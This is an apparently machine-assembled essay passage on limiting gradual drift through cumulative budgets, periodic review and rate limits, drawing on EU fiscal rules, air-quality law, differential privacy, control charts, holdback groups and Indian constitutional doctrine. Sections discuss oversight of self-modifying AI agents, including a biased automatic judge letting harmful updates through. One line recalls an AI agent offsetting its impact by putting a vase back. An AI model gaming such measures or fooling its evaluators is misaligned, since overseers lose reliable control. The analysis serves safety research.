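A cumulative budget is a running total with a limit. The institution adds each approved change to the total. When the total reaches the limit, the institution stops approving changes or makes them pass a harder test, such as a two-thirds vote. Unlike a step cap, a budget of 10 points for a decade limits the total change to 10 points, whether the government makes it in ten steps or a thousand. Officials also have less need to argue about which changes belong together, because splitting a project in two doesn't reduce how much of the budget it uses.

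### Charging for the path or for the distance

Suppose a government links its databases, and each link reduces citizens' privacy by 1 point. Its budget allows a total loss of 10 points, and it has used this up on ten links. It then finds that three of the links catch almost no fraud.

If the budget counts path length, repealing those three links adds another 3 points of change, which would exceed the limit. The useless links stay, and a rule meant to protect privacy prevents the government from restoring some of it. If the budget counts net displacement, the repeal is allowed and the total falls to 7.

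The government can now spend those 3 points again, which gives ministers a reason to look for easier ways to earn them. Suppose the official privacy index counts registers of personal data, and one ministry owns dozens that nobody has opened in twenty years. Deleting three of them earns 3 points and lets the government add three new links.

| After the first ten links, the government tries to | Account charging path length | Account charging net displacement | Real loss of privacy if it goes ahead |
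|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal three useless links | 13, so blocked | 7 | 7 |
| Delete three unused registers | 13, so blocked | 7 | 10 |
| Delete three registers and add three links | 16, so blocked | 10 | 13 |

After ten rounds of deleting and linking, the government has 40 links, but the account still shows 10. This is the same offsetting that led the AI agent to put the vase back on the belt.

One compromise is to let repeals through without counting them against the budget or restoring any of it. Corrections can then always pass, and a government can't regain budget by deleting unused registers. But a government that tries ten links and withdraws them all has used up its budget despite being back where it started, so it may stop experimenting. A more lenient version restores budget only when the government repeals the change that used it. This suits taxes better than databases, because repealing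 a tax change restores the old rate, whereas copies of data made while a link was open can remain after it closes.

### What to charge, and who may spend the budget

A budget protects an unmeasured value only if the amount deducted for each change reflects that value. Under futarchy, deducting gains in measured welfare would just limit improvements. The deduction has to use at least a rough proxy for what the measure omits, such as the number of people whose records a link exposes. Deducting the same amount for every change is simpler, but it encourages the reverse of salami tactics, where someone puts ten links in a single bill. Deducting by size requires an estimate. Forecasts tend to come from people who want the change to pass, while measurements arrive only after approval and pick up the effects of events that the government didn't cause.

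A cumulative budget must also specify whether old changes eventually stop counting, as they do after three years under Australia's rules for company purchases. Fixed periods are looser than a rolling window, because a government can use 10 points in the last month of one decade and 10 more in the first month of the next.

A cumulative budget also needs a rule for who may raise its limit. If an ordinary majority can do so, each increase may become another small approved change. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit about 80 times since 1960. Requiring a larger majority makes an increase harder to get, including when the country needs one.

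A limited budget also makes the order of proposals matter. Suppose each change uses 1 point of a 10-point budget, and proposals offer gains in welfare spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the institution takes the first ten that arrive, their gains average 5 and total about 50. If it accepts only gains above 8, it has to wait for about 50 proposals, but the total is about 90. This is a reason to raise the adoption margin from the start, instead of waiting until the budget has nearly run out.

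### The EU's control account

The European Union has used both a step limit and a cumulative budget for public spending since it reformed its fiscal rules in 2024. The Council, where national ministers meet, recommends a maximum growth rate for each country's net expenditure over several years. Net expenditure excludes interest and some other items, and allows for changes in taxes. The European Commission records a debit in the country's control account when spending grows faster than recommended, and a credit when it grows more slowly. The Council's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) sets thresholds of 0.3% of GDP for one year's debit and 0.6% for the cumulative balance.

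The same document works through an imaginary country with a recommended growth rate of 2%. The first cumulative figure includes a saving from 2024.

| Year | Actual growth in net expenditure | Annual balance, % of GDP | Cumulative balance, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| 2026 | 1.7% | −0.12 | −0.39 |
| 2027 | 2.7% | +0.25 | −0.13 |
| 2028 | 2.4% | +0.14 | +0.02 |

Early restraint offsets later overspending, so the account measures the net deviation from the path. Because it adds up gaps in growth, the balance shows roughly how far the level of spending now stands above the path. A government that overshoots by 0.25% of GDP in each of two years, then follows the recommended growth rate, keeps a steady balance of about 0.5% and never crosses either threshold. But it goes on borrowing about an extra 0.5% of GDP every year, and the account doesn't track the total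 of that extra borrowing.

Crossing a threshold leads to a report only if public debt exceeds 60% of GDP and the deficit exceeds 0.5%. The report can start a formal procedure against the country, but crossing a threshold does not stop any spending. For countries with less debt, the account only provides information. In 2025 Bulgaria overshot by 2.1% of GDP, seven times the annual threshold, but the account led to no report because Bulgaria's debt was about 30% of GDP. Bulgaria later faced a procedure over its deficit.

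Spain and Slovenia also exceeded the annual threshold in 2025, with debits of 0.4% and 1.4% of GDP. Both had enough debt for a report, but neither received one because of an exemption for defence spending. The European Commission's *Fiscal Statistical Tables* (2026) explain how this "national escape clause" works. From 2025 to 2028, a country may exceed its path by the amount its defence spending has risen since a reference year, up to 1.5% of GDP. The Commission keeps a second account that leaves out this extra spending, and compares it only with the cumulative threshold. The Commission had only just recommended Spain's exemption, and assumed that the Council would approve it. In that first full round, the control account did not lead to a debt report on any country.

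The exemption is thus two and a half times the cumulative threshold. According to *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*, it was in force for 16 member states by late 2025. Governments adopted it openly in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it is hardly unnoticed drift. But Pieter Hasekamp, who chairs the EU's advisory fiscal board, warned in Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area* that the flexibility "must not become a back door for broader fiscal loosening". A year later, the Commission offered to widen the clause to some energy measures. The Brussels Times' *EU fiscal priorities sharpen as eastern borders face urgent socio-economic risks* gives the limits as 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total, within the existing 1.5%.

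The bigger weakness is that the balance returns to zero whenever the Council recommends a new path. A newly appointed government may ask for one, although the Council's document discourages repeated revisions. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands had a cumulative debit of 1.0% of GDP. In July 2026 the Council gave it a new path, which the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 24.11.2026 on the Draft Budgetary Plan of the Netherlands* (2026) sets out. The path allows spending to grow by up to 19.9% by 2030 from its actual 2025 level, which includes the old overshoot. Dutch debt is too low for the debit to have had consequences, but the balance also resets for countries with high debt unless they come under a debt procedure, which generally requires them to correct the accumulated excess.

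As EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reports, the Commission judged in November 2026 that six of 17 draft budgets for 2027, including the Dutch one, were at risk of seriously breaking the rules. It also expected public debt to keep rising relative to GDP across the EU. This does not yet show that the account has failed, because it is new and spending under the rules might have grown even faster without it. So far, though, the account has recorded spending more than it has limited it.

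### Air-quality increments in the United States

American air-pollution law has a budget with a much older baseline. National standards set a ceiling for each pollutant, but in 1977 Congress worried that pollution in places with clean air would gradually rise to that ceiling. It therefore limited how much dirtier their air could become, using allowances that lawyers call increments. For sulphur dioxide, the yearly average may rise by up to 2 micrograms per cubic metre in large national parks and wilderness areas, and by up to 20 in most other places.

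The baseline is the pollution in an area when the first large polluter applies for a permit there after the rules take effect. Every later applicant is measured against the same baseline. Suppose the baseline is 12 micrograms and the increment, the total increase allowed above it, is 20. One power station adds 9 and another adds 8. A third would add only 5, but the combined increase would be 22, so it can't have a permit. If the baseline moved up after each permit, all three would be within the limit, because each adds less than half the increment.

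If an old smelter then closed, removing 4 micrograms from the air, the total with the third station would be 18 and the permit could go ahead. The law therefore gives credit for reversals, as the EU's account does. This credit is harder to fake than credit for deleting an unused register, because the air has to get cleaner where the new plant would pollute it.

Nobody can measure the increment directly. Air monitors measure total pollution, so officials must use computer models to estimate how much of it comes from changes since the baseline date. In the early 2000s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used modelling and found that sulphur dioxide had exceeded the increments in Theodore Roosevelt National Park and other protected areas. North Dakota made different assumptions, including about how much its power stations had emitted in the baseline period, and found no violation.

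Small sources have been another gap in cumulative budgets. A 2010 EPA rule let a new plant skip the full calculation if it would add less than 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter to the yearly average of fine particles. The increment in most areas is 4, so fourteen plants adding 0.29 each could together exceed it without anyone calculating the total. A federal appeals court struck down the exemption in 2013, after the EPA conceded that the rule left officials too little discretion to look further when an area had almost used up its increment.

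States may decide how to share out an increment, but they usually do it first come, first served. A cement works that applies this year can use up the increment that a cleaner, more valuable factory would have needed next year. A state can also ask to move an area into a looser class, where the sulphur dioxide increment is 40 instead of 20. This change requires public hearings and the governor's approval, and no state has made it. Several Native American tribes have instead moved their reservations into the strictest class, starting with the Northern Cheyenne in 1977.

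National sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1980. This is mostly because of other rules and the switch from coal to gas, so we can infer little about the increments from the decline. The increments do show that an institution can keep a fixed baseline in force for decades if what it limits is physical and someone keeps modelling it.

### Privacy budgets

The clearest accounting comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's data, and let M be the noisy procedure. The procedure has privacy loss ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible answers S:

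P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Including your data makes any answer at most 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. IAPP's *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* reports that theorists generally consider values below 0.1 very safe and values below 1 probably acceptable.

Privacy losses from separate queries add up, a rule known as basic composition. If one person's data can make one answer up to e^ε₁ times as likely and a second up to e^ε₂ times as likely, it can make the pair up to e^(ε₁+ε₂) times as likely. Ten queries with a loss of 0.1 each therefore use up a budget of 1. The rule holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers, so splitting a question into parts does not get around the budget.

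Basic composition assumes that every answer leaks information in the worst direction. A more advanced theorem allows for partial cancellation, much as random steps produce less displacement than aligned ones. For 100 queries with a privacy loss of 0.1 each, the basic total is 10. If the publisher accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, the advanced total is 6.3. Under both rules the total never goes down, because a publisher cannot take back an answer that someone has already seen. The budget is therefore right to count every step here, rather than the net change from the starting point.

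Apple began collecting data with differential privacy in 2016, for example to learn which emoji people used. It did not publish its privacy budget, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked it out from the software for *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017). Each item sent to Apple had a privacy loss of 1 or 2. 9to5Mac reported the team's overall figure for macOS as 6, but in the paper they found that four types of data together could reach 16 in a day. The system refilled the budget every day.

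Refilling the budget every day removes any limit on the total loss. After 30 days, the bound on a user's loss is 480, and it rises by 16 with each further day the user takes part. Even one day at 16 allows an answer to be almost nine million times as likely with one person's data as without it. These are upper bounds, so the actual leak may be much smaller, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that it is. Access Now notes that Apple kept the data for up to three months, which makes it odd to count the loss one day at a time.

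Apple disputed many of the findings. It told Wired that users had to opt in, and it rejected the researchers' view of how far it could link data to particular people. It also says it stores no identifiers with the reports. That is a real safeguard, but it requires users to trust Apple, and differential privacy on the user's device was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

Apple has since published its budgets, but they still apply by the day. Its documentation lists an epsilon of 4 for emoji, with one report a day, and 8 for typed words, with two reports a day. For a later feature that finds popular photo locations, Apple described a system that combines reports from many phones before anyone can read them, so each person gets the same protection with much less noise.

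A privacy budget can come under pressure to grow even if it doesn't reset daily. In April 2021, the US Census Bureau released trial data for redrawing electoral districts with a total epsilon of 12.2. Users complained that the figures were too inaccurate, and the Bureau raised epsilon to 19.61 for the final version that June. It made this trade-off between accuracy and privacy in public, but people who wanted accurate figures were better organised than people who might lose a little privacy.

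### Limits on accumulated error

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, tools and code, and keep the versions that seem to work better. Luck can make a useless edit look like an improvement. In *PACE* (2026), agents that accepted every apparent gain adopted 13 to 21 edits per run on average, and an audit found that 72% to 100% of them were not improvements. The smallest model lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest had no net harm. When edits had to pass a statistical test, the agents adopted fewer than one per run.

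A test that allows a 5% chance of error each time could still accept about 50 out of a thousand useless edits. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, therefore put a limit on the whole series. If the chance of accepting a useless edit at attempt k is at most αₖ, the chance of ever accepting one is at most the sum of all the αₖ. One schedule is:

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the series runs. With δ = 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler schedule that halves the allowance each time. Failed attempts also use up their share, and restarting the program must not reset the count. By contrast, the rule for medical software returns a test's error allowance once the test falls outside a moving window. In *Self-Evolving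 Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), an agent that has exhausted its budget keeps its current version.

Wu and colleagues tested their schedule on an agent tuning a program for numerical calculations. When the agent adopted anything that looked better in eight quick trials, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that didn't improve the program. With the summed budget, no runs did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the agent needed about nine times as many trials. A flat 5% limit on each test also produced no errors, with fewer trials than the summed budget and a slightly better result.

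In four simulated settings, the summed budget reduced errors from 3.4–4% of runs under the flat limit to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and it rejected more real improvements, so the agents ended up performing worse. A summed budget becomes more valuable as the series gets longer, and these runs had only 40 rounds, too few to reach the point where a flat limit should do badly.

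An error budget also doesn't protect unmeasured values such as privacy, because it limits only mistakes about whether a change raises the measure. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tracking drift. It proves a similar result for summed errors, then separately bounds how much an agent's performance changes across tasks, counting both gains and losses as change. That bound gets looser with more updates, so it describes path length but sets no fixed limit on it.

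### Paralysis or slower drift

The main objection to cumulative budgets is that a lifetime budget eventually forbids all change, while a renewable one allows the same drift more slowly. The first half is only partly true of error budgets, because an agent can keep making changes forever if it gathers more evidence for each one. The table shows how many trials are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, using Wu and colleagues' formula for a simple test and a total error limit of 5%.

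| Attempt | Allowed chance of error | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 3,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00000005% | 7,600 |

The ten-thousandth attempt needs only about three times as much evidence as the first. But real gains are harder to approve if the number of trials can't grow. In one simulation that stopped each test at 512 trials, a real gain had a 29% chance of passing at a flat 5% limit but a 4.6% chance at the tenth attempt under the summed budget. Even the best possible test would have raised that chance to only 14.6%. Wu and colleagues prove that approvals must eventually stop if the evidence from any one attempt can't exceed a fixed strength.

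Agents can also get stuck because Cai and colleagues' basic rule counts all the change it permits on tasks that already work as a possible loss. If the rule permits 4 points of change on those tasks and measurement error is 2 points, no further improvement can pass once an agent's score reaches 94.2%, so an agent that fails 5% of its tasks is already stuck. A rule based on each candidate's actual losses can allow further improvement, though small gains at high scores take more testing to verify.

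The objection applies fully to budgets that limit the size of policy changes, because more evidence can't make a change smaller. A government with a budget of 10 points could avoid running out by halving the allowance for each new reform, but the first reform could then use 5 points and the tenth only about 0.01.

Whether stopping is a fault depends on whether the loss can be undone. Privacy losses often can't be. Someone with enough accurate answers about a database can reconstruct its records, and raising the limit does not make the earlier answers less revealing. Air quality does recover, so when a smelter closes, it makes sense to let a new plant use its share of the budget. For most laws, a lifetime budget charged on net displacement would still permit any reform that kept the country within 10 points of where it began, but after fifty years that starting point may suit nobody.

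Such a budget eventually needs a refill, and how much of the objection still applies depends on the terms. A budget of 10 points that renews automatically every decade limits only the rate of change, not the total. If the government must instead ask voters for each 10 points, they can make the large decision that Kahn's railway passengers never got to make. They can make it properly only if the request states the total distance from the original baseline. A government asking for its fifth refill would have to state that it had already moved the country 40 points, or 50 if it had also spent the original budget.

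## Periodic review against an old baseline

When a government asks voters to refill its budget, it reports the total drift by adding up the estimates officials made when they approved each change. If officials estimated that each of 40 database links would reduce privacy by 1 point, but each actually reduced it by 1.5, the government will report a loss of 40 points when the real loss is 60. A periodic review measures the drift without relying on those estimates. At set intervals, reviewers measure the present state, compare it with a stored record of an earlier one, and act if the gap exceeds a threshold. They might halt further changes of the same kind, propose repeals or put the whole series to a vote.

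How tightly periodic review limits drift depends on the threshold for action and the interval between reviews. Suppose reviewers act on any loss of more than 10 points, the step cap is 1 point, and 25 changes pass between reviews. A loss of 9 points at one review leads to no action, and by the next review the loss could be 34. Displacement cannot exceed the threshold plus the most that can change between two reviews, or 35 points here. Unlike n × d, this limit does not grow with the length of the series, but it holds only if the reviewers' action stops the drift.

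### Detecting a slow shift

A machine that fills bottles can drift so slowly that each bottle looks much like the one before. Factories have therefore used control charts since the 1920s to compare each reading with a long-run average. On the most common kind, an inspector investigates any reading more than three standard deviations from that average. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a statistical software maker, gives the false alarm rate as one in every 370 readings when nothing has changed.

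If the average then rises by one standard deviation, a reading crosses the upper limit only when it is two standard deviations above the new average. This happens about 2.3% of the time, so the inspector waits 44 readings on average for the first alarm. The chart is slow to reveal the shift because the inspector compares each reading with the limits separately, so a long run of moderately high readings doesn't trigger an alarm.

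A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the readings up. Write yᵢ for the number of standard deviations by which reading i exceeds the old average. The running sum is:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and the inspector investigates when C passes a limit h. A second sum tracks falls in the same way. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, SigmaXL calculates that the chart takes 10.38 readings on average to detect a rise of one standard deviation, with a false alarm every 465 readings. It detects such a rise about four times as fast as the three-sigma limit and gives fewer false alarms.

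Suppose an office has long taken 20 days to process a benefit claim, with a standard deviation of 2 days from month to month.

| Month | Average days | Standard deviations above 20 days | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 23 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 23 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 22 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
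| 9 | 24 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The sum passes 5 in month 10. No month came near the three-sigma limit of 26 days. A manager who compared each month with the previous one would have seen one rise of 3 days and no other rise above 2.

The choice of k determines which shifts the chart detects well. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the size of the shift one wants to detect, because a smaller k finds smaller shifts but is slow to detect large ones. An office that has just tried to fix a problem can also start the next sum at 2.5 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift to 6.35 readings, but with a false alarm every 430 readings.

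All of this depends on keeping the old average as the target. Suppose one approved change each month slows claims by 0.1 days. Leaving out random variation, the sum passes 5 at the 24th change, when claims take 2.4 days longer than before. But if the office reset its target each month to the average of the previous twelve, the latest figure would be only 0.65 days above the target. That is less than the allowance of 1 day, so the sum would stay at zero however long the drift went on.

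### Holdback groups in online services

A control chart can show that claims have slowed, but the cause may be a new rule or a flu epidemic. Online companies can separate the two by keeping an old version of their service running for a small group of users, known as a holdback or holdout group, while everyone else gets the new features. Both groups live through the same holidays and news, so the difference between them comes from the features.

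Facebook's teams ran this kind of review every half-year with 1–5% of users, as Coleman wrote in *Introducing Holdouts* (2021). Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* describes the online marketplace's quarterly version. The company keeps 8% of its traffic out of all experiments for the quarter, then shows half of that group every newly adopted feature at once for several weeks while the other half keeps the old site.

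The joint effect is usually smaller than the sum of the separate estimates. Lee and Shen (2018) analysed the problem at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse* and found that the estimated gains from launched features add up to more than the features' true total effect. The main reason is that companies select features by their estimated gains, which favours estimates inflated by chance. Suppose that 100 features would each raise sales by 0.5%, and each test has a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the company launches only those with an estimated gain above 1.96%, about seven pass, all with inflated estimates. Their estimates average 2.4% and add up to about 17%, but the real total is 3.5%.

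Amazon's figures suggest that the gap can be large. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, shrank the estimate from each of the company's 2023 experiments towards the average for all experiments, by more when the test was noisier. The corrected total was nearly 60% below the simple sum. Kessler did not check this against a holdback group, and the calculation assumes that features do not affect one another. Another remedy, which *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) recommends, is to choose the winners with one part of the data and estimate their gains with the rest.

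Features can also interfere with each other. Etsy gives a made-up example in which one team turns the navigation bar orange and another turns the shopping cart icon orange, making the cart hard to find. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* adds that two features may capture the same gain, so the second contributes less than its own test suggested. In *Holdouts*, Martini (2023), writing for a company that sells experiment software, thinks interference is rarely the cause and cites evidence from Microsoft that unexpected interactions are rare and tiny. He considers a joint effect worth celebrating if it is 80% of the sum of the individual effects, and a sign that something is wrong if it is 20%. Occasionally, he writes, a whole series of apparent successes turns out to have achieved nothing or done harm.

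Cumulative drift is therefore worse than it looks on paper, because approving changes based on their estimated effect on one measure inflates those estimates much more than the estimates for anything else. If each of the seven launched features also reduced users' privacy by 1 point, the company would believe it had given up 7 points of privacy for a 17% gain, when the actual gain was 3.5%. Decision markets select on forecasts in the same way, which may explain part of the overestimate in Optimism's trial.

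Holdback groups also have practical limits. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing software changes, says that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. New features can also affect users in the holdback group. A Spotify user in the group, for example, may hear different music because friends have the new features. The holdback also affects users outside the group, because a feature that needs two people cannot work with someone in it. By the formula in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), if 10% of users are held back, a typical user in a small experiment gets the new feature on only about 90% of the connections that should have it.

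The main limitation of holdout groups is that companies do not keep them for long, because denying people improvements is unfair and maintaining two versions is expensive. Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* describes releasing the group every six months and starting a new one. Each review then covers only six months of changes, so the baseline moves and no one measures the total change.

### A fixed reference for AI agents

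*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a way to replace an old baseline without losing track of it, for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. An update has to beat the current version by a set amount on at least one main objective. It must also score no more than a set tolerance below a fixed reference version on every protected capability. If every test is correct, even a thousand accepted updates cannot take a protected capability more than one tolerance below the reference.

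As with the Baseline policy for medical software, a fixed reference does not protect later improvements, so the operators have a good reason to adopt a better one, as well as to retire one that has become outdated. Lonkar treats each replacement as an event that needs its own test, with fresh data and its own tolerance, comparing the new reference with the old one. After K replacements:

present score ≥ original score − (ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K)

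Here ε is the tolerance for ordinary updates and each ρ is the tolerance for one replacement. A protected capability can fall below its original level by at most ε plus the sum of the ρ values for all replacements so far, no matter how many updates happen in between. With ε = 2 and every ρ = 1, the greatest possible loss is 2 points before any replacement, 7 after five and 52 after fifty.

The triangle inequality still applies, but now to a few declared replacements, which people can watch more closely than thousands of updates. The total still has no limit unless someone sets one. Halving the tolerance at each replacement, starting from 1, would permanently limit the loss to 4 points.

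Such tests need a lot of data. In Lonkar's example, which allows for a gap of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first test of each capability takes 84,564 observations and the hundredth takes 231,929. The number rises because the permitted chance of error shrinks with each test. Checking the automatic judge that scores the agent takes about four-fifths of the observations, since an update may change the agent's style in a way that inflates the judge's scores.

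Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates with a judge that overrated updates by 0.25. A rule without the extra check accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series, and the full rule accepted none. But in another simulation, where the data for checking the judge understated its bias, the full rule accepted at least one harmful update in all 3,000 series. Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent. The bound also holds only if the measure and the mix of tasks stay the same, which is hard to guarantee over many years.

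### When the baseline ages

Some of the criteria for judging an old state eventually stop mattering. A privacy index from 1990 might count how many clerks can open a paper file and leave out face recognition. In Martini's example, a company keeps an old recommendation program for comparison, but that program has stopped learning from recent data. The new program beats it easily, mostly because the old one is out of date.

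A national assessment of American students is a good example of replacing a baseline carefully. It has tracked reading since 1971 and mathematics since 1973, using questions that hardly change. By 2004 some of the questions were outdated, so officials gave the old version to some students that year and a revised version to others. This let them distinguish the effects of changing the test from changes in the students. The method resembles Lonkar's test for a new reference, although its purpose was to link two scales rather than to limit a loss.

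Reviewers' standards can shift even if the old record stays the same. If people judge by what they have recently got used to, as they apparently do with the weather, a panel may describe a much-reduced service as normal. One remedy is for the panel to rescore the old record alongside the new one, with the dates removed. Suppose a panel in 2010 rated privacy at 8 out of 10, and a later panel rates it at 7 today. The loss looks like 1 point. But if the later panel has become easier to please and gives the 2010 record a 10, the loss by its standards is 3 points.

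### Countries have no holdback group

A holdback group is a real-world version of the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if nobody had made the changes. A country cannot keep 5% of its citizens under old laws, but it can introduce a policy in some regions first or compare itself with places that did not adopt it. California raised its tobacco tax in 1988, and economists later compared it with a weighted mix of other states whose cigarette sales had followed a similar path until then. They estimated that by 2000 Californians were each buying about 26 fewer packs a year than they would have without the programme.

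That method suits one large change with a clear date. A hundred small reforms have no single date from which to start the comparison, and over thirty years the other states will have passed hundreds of reforms too. Regional trials can also mislead if one place gains at another's expense. Martini describes this in online markets, where a feature may look good because it takes buyers from users who lack it. A holdback group has the same flaw. If ten regions each subsidise firms to move from the other nine, each region's evaluation may show a gain although the country as a whole gains nothing.

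Reviewers who find that the changes are harmful in total still don't know which one to withdraw, and by then it may be impossible to withdraw any single one. Suppose ten database links have together reduced privacy by 10 points, and offices have since closed their own registers because they rely on the links. Cutting one link would restore 1 point of privacy but leave an office without addresses. Each repeal looks like a mistake when considered separately, even though voters might have rejected the ten links as a package.

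Britain faced this difficulty after leaving the European Union. It had kept most EU-derived law in force to avoid gaps, and in 2022 the government proposed to let most of it lapse automatically at the end of 2023. As officials found more of these laws, their count rose from about 2,400 to more than 4,800. In May 2023 the government dropped the automatic deadline and instead listed about 600 laws to revoke, many of them already obsolete. A review may therefore do more good by stopping or redirecting a series of changes than by trying to restore the starting state.

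### India's basic structure doctrine

Courts in India compare constitutional amendments with a fixed core. The 1950 constitution lets Parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote in each house, and some amendments also need the approval of half the states. Parliament has amended it more than 100 times. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the Supreme Court held, seven to six, that Parliament may amend any provision but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure". Judges have since counted democracy, secularism, federalism and independent courts as part of that structure, but they have not agreed on a complete list.

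In 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to put her own disputed election beyond the reach of the courts, and the Supreme Court used the doctrine to strike that provision down. A 1976 amendment declared that Parliament's power to amend had no limit. The court rejected this too, in *Minerva Mills* (1980), reasoning that Parliament could not use a limited power to give itself an unlimited one. The ruling avoids the weakness of the American debt limit, which an ordinary majority can keep raising.

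One line of Indian cases comes close to cumulative drift. In 1951 Parliament created a list of laws, mainly on land reform, that courts could not strike down for violating fundamental rights. The list began with 13 laws, and later amendments lengthened it to 284. A few more laws looked minor next to a list that already had 200. In *I.R. Coelho* (2007), nine judges unanimously held that courts could review every law added since 24 April 1973, the date of the *Kesavananda* judgment, for damage to the basic structure. The court thus set a fixed baseline, but it also accepted the laws added before that date.

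Critics object that the constitution contains no such limit, and that unelected judges should not overrule a large elected majority by appeal to a principle they invented. Jagdeep Dhankhar, then India's vice-president, revived this complaint in 2023. The core is also vaguely defined, which adds to the complaint because politicians cannot know in advance which amendments judges will strike down.

Their best example is a 2015 case about the appointment of judges. Parliament had voted almost unanimously for a six-member commission to choose senior judges, and more than half the states had approved. The Supreme Court struck the commission down, by four judges to one, to protect judicial independence. But the system it restored, in which senior judges choose their colleagues, came from the court's own 1993 ruling. The 1950 text had the president appoint judges after consulting judges. The court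 was therefore defending a baseline that it had moved, in a case about its own power. The court's defenders can reply that any two members of the commission could have blocked a candidate, so the law minister and one outside member could have overruled all three judges on it.

The doctrine is also a weaker check on gradual change than its fixed core suggests. The court acts only when someone brings a case, and it considers the amendments in that case, not the total change since 1950. The doctrine also depends on judges who are willing to resist the government. In 1976, during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency, the same court ruled that people the government had jailed without trial could not challenge their detention.

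The basic structure doctrine mostly does not apply to ordinary laws. The court confirmed in 2024 that it will not strike down a statute merely for violating the basic structure, although it can still do so for breaching a specific provision of the constitution. In December 2023, Parliament passed an ordinary law that gave the government two of the three seats on the panel that selects election commissioners.

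## Cooling-off periods and limits on the rate of change

Courts and review panels need time to act, and a fast series of changes can far outpace them. There are three common ways to slow the series. A delay makes each approved change wait before it takes effect. A minimum gap forbids any new change until a set time after the last one. A double vote requires parliament to approve the same change twice, with an election in between.

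Suppose the step cap is 1 unit and the government proposes one full-size change a month, always in the same direction. Every vote succeeds, and elections take place every four years. The table shows how far policy has moved from its starting point.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap alone | 12 | 120 | 600 |
| One-year delay | 0 | 108 | 588 |
| Double vote | 0 | 96 | 576 |
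| One-year minimum gap | 1 | 10 | 50 |

The delay only postpones the start. Because several proposals can wait at the same time, policy moves 12 units a year from the second year on, the same rate as without the delay. The double vote holds changes back until an election and then lets 48 of them through together. Only the gap slows the series, and even the gap does not limit the total displacement.

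A delay works like a gap if nobody may propose the next change until the last one has taken effect. A gap is ineffective if it applies too narrowly. If each of twelve ministries has its own one-year gap, the country can again drift 12 units a year.

### What slowing a series can achieve

A gap between changes lets people see what one change did before they make the next. For example, a link between two government databases might cause leaks that come to light 18 months later. If the government adds one link a month, it will have added 17 more by then, but with a one-year gap it will have added only one. A delay before a change takes effect gives opponents time to read the proposal, organise and press for its withdrawal, but nobody can observe the change's effects during that time.

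A gap between changes also makes periodic review more effective, because policy can move less between reviews. With a threshold of 10 points and a review every two years, displacement is limited to 34 points if the government makes a 1-point change every month, and to 12 points if it must wait a year between those changes. Combining a gap with periodic review is probably the best use of a gap, since a gap alone doesn't limit total displacement and the review does.

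Delays can weaken a ratchet when the people who pass a change would gain power from it. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, gives the example of electoral law. France switched to proportional representation by ordinary legislation in 1985 and switched back in 1986. In Greece, a new electoral law applies to the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it, and otherwise to the one after that. This rule kept two successive governments from changing the system for the next election they faced. A left-wing government abolished the winning party's bonus seats in 2016 without two-thirds support, so the 2019 election took place under the old rules. The new government passed its own law in 2020, also without two-thirds. The 2016 law governed only the May 2023 election, and the 2020 law replaced it for the repeat election five weeks later.

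But slower drift is also harder to notice. Someone comparing today's policy with the one from five years ago would see a shift of 60 units if the policy changed monthly, but only 5 if it changed yearly. Time to think between changes may not prevent drift either, since Quinn's self-torturer has a week between settings and still ends up in agony.

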